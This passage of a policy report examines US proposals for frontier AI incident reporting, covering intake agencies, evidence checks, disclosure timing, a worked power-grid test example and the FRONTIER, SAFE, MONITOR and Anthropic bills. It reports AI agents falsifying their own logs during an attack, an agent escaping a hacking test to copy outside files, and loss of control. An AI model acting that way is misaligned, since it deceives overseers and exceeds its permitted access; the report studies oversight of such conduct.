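### Who receives the report, and who else must know

The office that receives reports needs technical staff, secure storage and somebody on duty at all hours. The NRC has a duty officer around the clock and dedicated telephone lines to nuclear plants. In the Australian Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI emailed a general public inbox.

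FAS proposes that BIS receive the reports, sort them by urgency and distribute them to other agencies. BIS already has the power to demand information from industry. But it also issued the order that shut down Fable 5, so a developer might fear that a frank report would lead to another such order. Fist and colleagues would make the Commerce Department the government's lead on frontier AI and give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI understands the models better than BIS does, but it has no enforcement powers and currently gets less than a fifth of that funding.

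CAISI could run a single intake desk and pass urgent reports to the agencies that can act, including BIS, CISA and the police. It could also take reports of near misses under stronger confidentiality, as NASA does for pilots. This protection should not cover actual break-ins, because regulators need to know about them.

A central store of reports would attract spies. The office could reduce the risk by leaving most technical detail on the developer's systems until an official needs it.

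The developer should notify victims directly, at the same time as it notifies the government. In most of the 2026 cases the victim had noticed nothing, and sending the notice through an agency would delay it. The developer should also help repair the damage. Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations "patch their systems", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A statute could require this help, and let police briefly delay a notice that would ruin an investigation.

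When a test reveals a danger but nobody has been attacked, there is no victim to notify, so the developer should warn the makers of any vulnerable software. The government should warn the hospitals, utilities or banks that depend on it.

### How to check what developers say

Officials cannot judge a report without the underlying evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system, along with access to the system itself, and information about the tools the agent used. The law should require developers to keep all of these, as aircraft operators must keep flight recorders. Developers should also store the logs where the agent cannot alter them, because agents falsified some of their own logs during the Hugging Face attack.

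Someone must then examine the evidence. Under ARI's plan, government teams would test the models, and a separate team would inspect each company's practices the way Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. Model tests could reveal a dangerous result that a developer had ignored, and inspectors could find that it had never run the test.

ARI concedes that government staff probably could not keep up with examining every developer as the industry grew. It proposes letting accredited private auditors share the work once there were enough good ones, with government examiners always doing some of it. The companies would pay the auditors through a fund that the regulator controls, which should make the auditors less afraid of losing a client. A reporting law could start smaller by giving officials the power to inspect records and repeat tests when a report looked incomplete.

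The law would need to penalize knowingly false reports and missing records heavily enough to deter a frontier developer. Otherwise, a developer could lose less money by concealing a serious incident than by reporting it.

### What becomes public, and when

ARI would keep most filings on automated research confidential, publish annual totals and require public summaries only about safety, evaluation and oversight. Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure but would send some especially sensitive information only to the government. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the SEC's Form 8-K. These reports would be quick and public but, like those under the form's cybersecurity item, would cover only incidents that matter to investors. Private companies would not have to file them unless Congress also reversed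 the 2012 changes that let more large firms stay private, as Strauss and colleagues recommend.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that reports could guide attackers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a control system may teach others to do the same, whereas a notice that a reactor pump has failed does not help anyone damage another reactor.

Withholding the technical details until software makers have issued fixes, with a set limit on any extension, would address most of this objection. The objection still applies to methods that no patch can block, such as a way to make a new pathogen, and the government may need to keep those secret indefinitely.

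Systematic monitoring has made aviation, nuclear power and health care safer, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), but there is no agreed way to interpret reports of AI incidents. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a public count of break-ins means little unless readers also know how many test runs the company searched.

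Another NRC rule worth copying requires a plant to notify the agency within four hours of an event that affects public health or safety and for which the company plans a news release. A similar rule for AI would have left a dated record of whether Anthropic told the government about Mythos before it told the public.

The law should also require the agency that receives these reports to respond publicly. Otherwise, it could collect alarming reports and publish nothing, leaving the public no better informed than it was in 2026. Congress could set a deadline for the agency to publish either its assessment of each serious report or its reasons for delay. A court could enforce this duty because it would require a specific action.

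### Example: a model that can attack power systems

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a simulated power grid with no internet connection. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer sees that the model has taken control of circuit breakers in three of ten attempts. It seems to have used a previously unknown flaw in software that real utilities run. The reporting deadline starts then, even though nobody has confirmed the flaw.

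The company has until 10 a.m. on Tuesday to send its first notice to the federal intake desk:

> An unreleased model took control of simulated circuit breakers in three of ten attempts this morning. It appears to have exploited an unknown flaw in control software that utilities use. We have found no sign that it reached an outside system. We have suspended about 400 employees' access to an earlier version while we test it. We do not yet understand how the model found the flaw. Our duty contact is available at all hours at the number below.

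The same day, the company sends the software's maker the technical details of the flaw. The company does not need to reveal how it trained the model. The intake desk alerts CISA and the Energy Department, which can privately advise utilities to isolate the affected equipment.

The second report is due on Thursday, three days after discovery:

> We repeated the test 40 times, and the model succeeded 13 times. The earlier version failed in all 40 attempts. The software's maker has confirmed the flaw and expects to issue a fix in five weeks. We previously reported that 400 employees had access to the earlier version, but the correct number is 460. We have kept the model off all other networks and preserved the logs.

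A full written report follows within 30 days. It describes the prompts and tools the testers used, the likely cause, any similar results from earlier models, who can use the model now, and what the developer plans to do with it. CAISI repeats the main test itself, because the developer may have made the task too easy or missed a way to make the model perform better.

The first public summary is also due on day 30, before the fix is ready, so it does not name the software:

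> We found that an unreleased model could take control of equipment in a simulated electricity network. We told the government and the maker of the affected software within a day. We have found no evidence that the model attacked a real network. Government testers have reproduced our main result. We will publish a fuller account by day 90, unless officials announce a delay.

The agency publishes its own assessment at the same time, stating what CAISI tested, how serious it considers the danger and whether it has taken any action. By day 90 the fix should have been available for several weeks, but utilities can be slow to update old equipment. If many are still exposed, officials can extend the delay by another 30 days and publicly announce the extension.

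None of these reports would stop the company from releasing the model on day 31. To prevent that, officials would need the company's agreement or a separate legal power.

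## What would the bills before Congress require of developers and of the government?

The main frontier AI bills before Congress would all create a legal power to stop a dangerous model. But as their sponsors and analysts describe them, the bills put firmer duties on the developers that report a danger than on the officials who receive the report.

The proposals are at different stages. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The same day two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which had become a discussion draft by early December. Senator Adam Schiff,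 a Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Anthropic has also written a draft bill and circulated it among lawmakers. *Politico* published that draft in October.

In this table, a dash means that the accounts cited here do not describe the provision. The FRONTIER column follows the July version unless an entry mentions the revision.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
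|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with large revenue and AI spending, and more duties for the very largest | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | The largest developers |
| What developers report, and how fast | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Incidents; deadline — | — | Critical safety incidents; deadline — |
| Who tests or audits | Private organisations, licensed for the largest developers | Government staff inside the companies | Private organisations | Private evaluators that certify themselves |
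| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The commerce secretary, before release or by emergency order | The Commerce Department, by refusing approval | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What developers publish | Safety frameworks and information about models | — | — | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| Effect on state law | July: overrides state rules on the same subjects. Revision: keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |
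| When it starts | Main rules within 180 days; frameworks and first audits after a year | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | — | — |

### What would count as an incident

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but broadens two of them. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The bill drops that condition. An agent that escaped from a hacking test and copied a stranger's files would probably be reportable as a loss of control, even though nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

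However, the bill does not define "loss of control". A developer could argue that it kept control of an escaped agent because it could have switched the agent off at any time. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive the reports. It would require that official to make rules on other subjects, but not on the definition of an incident. A court might therefore have to settle any dispute about the phrase.

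The bill sets a much higher threshold for restricting a model than for reporting an incident. The commerce secretary could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as California does, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Officials might learn of a break-in within three days and still have no power to restrict the model.

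Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the attack that inspired it.

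### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would miss

The July bill defines a developer as "large" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, which face the strictest checks, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

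Because a company must pass both financial tests, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would not count as large. It could train a model as powerful as its competitors' without publishing a safety framework.

The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. It requires a published review every two years, but only of whether the thresholds should go up. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

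### Who would check the developers' claims

The July bill would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer has followed its own published framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. A very large developer would also have to let a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" judge whether the developer's framework and safety work are good enough.

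A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a one in 100 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who multiplied the two would put the expected loss at $10 million, which the benefits of a commercially successful model could easily outweigh. The wording does not require this calculation, but it lets evaluators approve a model that carries a real chance of disaster. Hashim and colleagues describe even the revised FRONTIER Act as having no binding federal safety standards.

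Evaluators have a reason to be careful, because the government must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, supports this approach. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

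Anthropic's draft would also have a market of evaluators, but they would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators must register with the Commerce Department but can certify their own competence, and that the department can never set standards for them. Developers may pay them directly as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The ban on payment by result does not remove that incentive, because a developer can hire a different evaluator next time.

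Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the developer deployed it, even for internal use. This would require far more technical staff than CAISI can employ on its present budget.

SAFE goes further than the other bills in two more ways. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The main difficulty with existing hacking law is having to prove that somebody at the developer meant to break in, and under SAFE a company in Hugging Face's position might be able to recover its losses without that proof.

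### What the government would owe in return

If a bill says that the commerce secretary "may" stop a model, the secretary can read an alarming report and lawfully do nothing. Courts can normally order the government to act only when a statute requires a specific step, so whether the public gets an answer depends on the duties that each bill attaches to a report or a decision.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, most of these duties begin when the secretary acts. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill provides for court review of emergency orders in Washington and for a hearing at which the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. The secretary must send Congress each order and must also report to it twice a year.

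If this had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have had the right to make the Commerce Department defend its decision, and Congress would have officially received the order.

It would have changed much less in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and the government issued no order against it. A report to Congress every six months might mention such a model, but could arrive long after companies needed to prepare, and Congress would not necessarily publish it. The duties to explain are stronger when officials restrict a model than when they decide to leave it alone, although the public may need the reasons just as much in the second case.

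The MONITOR Act would force officials to make a decision each time a developer wanted to release a model, because the developer would need their approval first. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, and the company would have good reason to press for an answer and, if it got none, to complain publicly. But an approval alone would show the public only that officials were satisfied. People deciding whether to use the model would also want to know what officials had tested and found.

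Schiff argued for binding oversight at a conference on 8 October. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports him saying that profit and competition make voluntary restraint hard to sustain, because a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind the others. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would reduce that problem among American companies, but not between them and developers abroad.

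### When the government misses its deadline

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The government has until 31 March to decide, or until 30 April if it takes the extension. If it has not answered by 1 May, the developer can go ahead regardless of the model's capabilities.

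The deadline protects companies from a government that blocks a product by ignoring it. Without one, a company with better connections could get an answer in a week while a competitor waited months. The deadline also gives officials a strong reason to hire enough evaluators and start testing on the first day.

A dangerous model could get through because the office is busy. This is most likely when several developers submit models at once, and competitors often release new models within weeks of each other. The models that are hardest to assess would also take the longest, so they would be the most likely to reach day 60 without an answer.

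If the company deployed the model on 1 May, the public would not know whether officials had tested it and found nothing wrong or had never examined it. A clause requiring the government to announce each missed deadline, and how far its tests had got, would remove the ambiguity without delaying the company further.

Gottheimer and Lawler also announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would ask NIST to develop ways for organisations to find AI agents on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These methods could help victims detect intrusions themselves, which most victims failed to do in 2026.

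### Anthropic's version, in which a judge decides

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could not stop the model on its own. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to do so.

The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same threshold of casualties or damage as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed caused harm on that scale. The power could still apply, because the test concerns what a model might do next, but officials would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was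 imminent without an earlier one to cite.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Courts often give some weight to an agency's technical judgement, so this deliberately weakens the government's position. The judge must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but the government's lawyers, unlike the developer's, could not cite the text to support their argument.

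After the June shutdown, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. Its draft would have required the Commerce Department to show its evidence to someone outside the administration first. Going to court need not take months, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours in ordinary emergencies. A court case would also leave a record, and unless the judge sealed it, the public might learn more about the danger than it has from any federal review so far.

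But the department would not have to go to court, and officials who preferred to avoid a public fight could take no action on an evaluator's warning. The 72-hour limit applies to the evaluator, not to the department.

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency and officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. Hashim says this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Whether that is right depends partly on whether the commerce secretary had the power to issue the June export order. If not, the draft would replace an unreliable power with a slower but clearer one. If the order was lawful, the draft would take away the only tool that has stopped a frontier model.

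An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the proposal lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, one of its sharpest critics, prefers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research to FRONTIER's. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone. That fear is a poor basis for a law that would cover every developer, though it is understandable after June.

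### A national rule or a national minimum

The two versions of the FRONTIER Act differ most on state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill generally preserved the states' authority over how people deploy and use AI.

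State attorneys general could at least have opted in to receive certain reports. California could have learned more about some incidents from the federal government than it does under its own narrow definition, while losing the ability to add requirements later.

Trahan's revision would set a federal minimum, displacing weaker state laws but leaving states free to enforce laws at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). SAFE and MONITOR also leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards.

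Anthropic's draft takes the older approach and would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. As written, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

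Companies want a federal law mainly to avoid different rules in different states. Lieu presents their choice as regulation by the federal government or by 50 states, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules. His offer would therefore give companies a common minimum but leave some of the variation they want to avoid, which weakens their main reason for supporting a federal law.

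### What can pass

Some supporters still hope to pass a law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that his bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November. He also said Congress could combine it with 11 other AI bills and vote on the package in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again to revive it.

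Democrats will control both chambers from January. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

With those majorities, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they cannot override a veto on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

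President Trump has given little sign that he would sign a strong bill. In September he dismissed as a "hoax" the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world, and suggested that regulation could drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The SI Force has been considering mandatory reporting, so a narrow bill on incidents may have better prospects than a licensing system. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates, and that this part of the debate could move quickly.

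Preemption of state law is the obvious concession for Democrats to offer in exchange for Republican votes. The July FRONTIER Act, which limited state law, had three Republican sponsors. Obernolte has not yet joined the revised version, which protects state law. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Democrats have become less willing to accept preemption as states have prepared stronger rules, and Democrats now have the votes to refuse it in the House. Some Republicans may support the bills for other reasons. Moran, who co-sponsored the kill switch bill, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028.

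Democrats must also decide which of their committees will write the bill. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who used to chair the Commerce Committee and may do so again, has published a framework. It would direct NIST to write safety standards and would require developers to report any loss of control over an autonomous agent, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

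Even if Congress agreed quickly, the bills would take a long time to have much effect. If a president signed the July FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, its main rules would be due by 28 August 2027 and developers would publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028. If SAFE were signed on the same day, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. By comparison, eight months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the introduction of the MONITOR Act.

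SAFE's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so officials could stop a model during those 18 months. But they would have to rely mostly on what developers chose to tell them, because the bill's testing and most of its other duties would not yet be in force. Requiring simple incident reports from the day the emergency power begins would fix much of this, since a company can describe a break-in before the government writes safety standards.

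Congress may get information sooner through the change of majority than through any of these bills. From January, Democratic committee chairs can seek subpoenas for test records and question executives in public without the president's signature. The states may also act first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and none of the bills that would override state law has passed.
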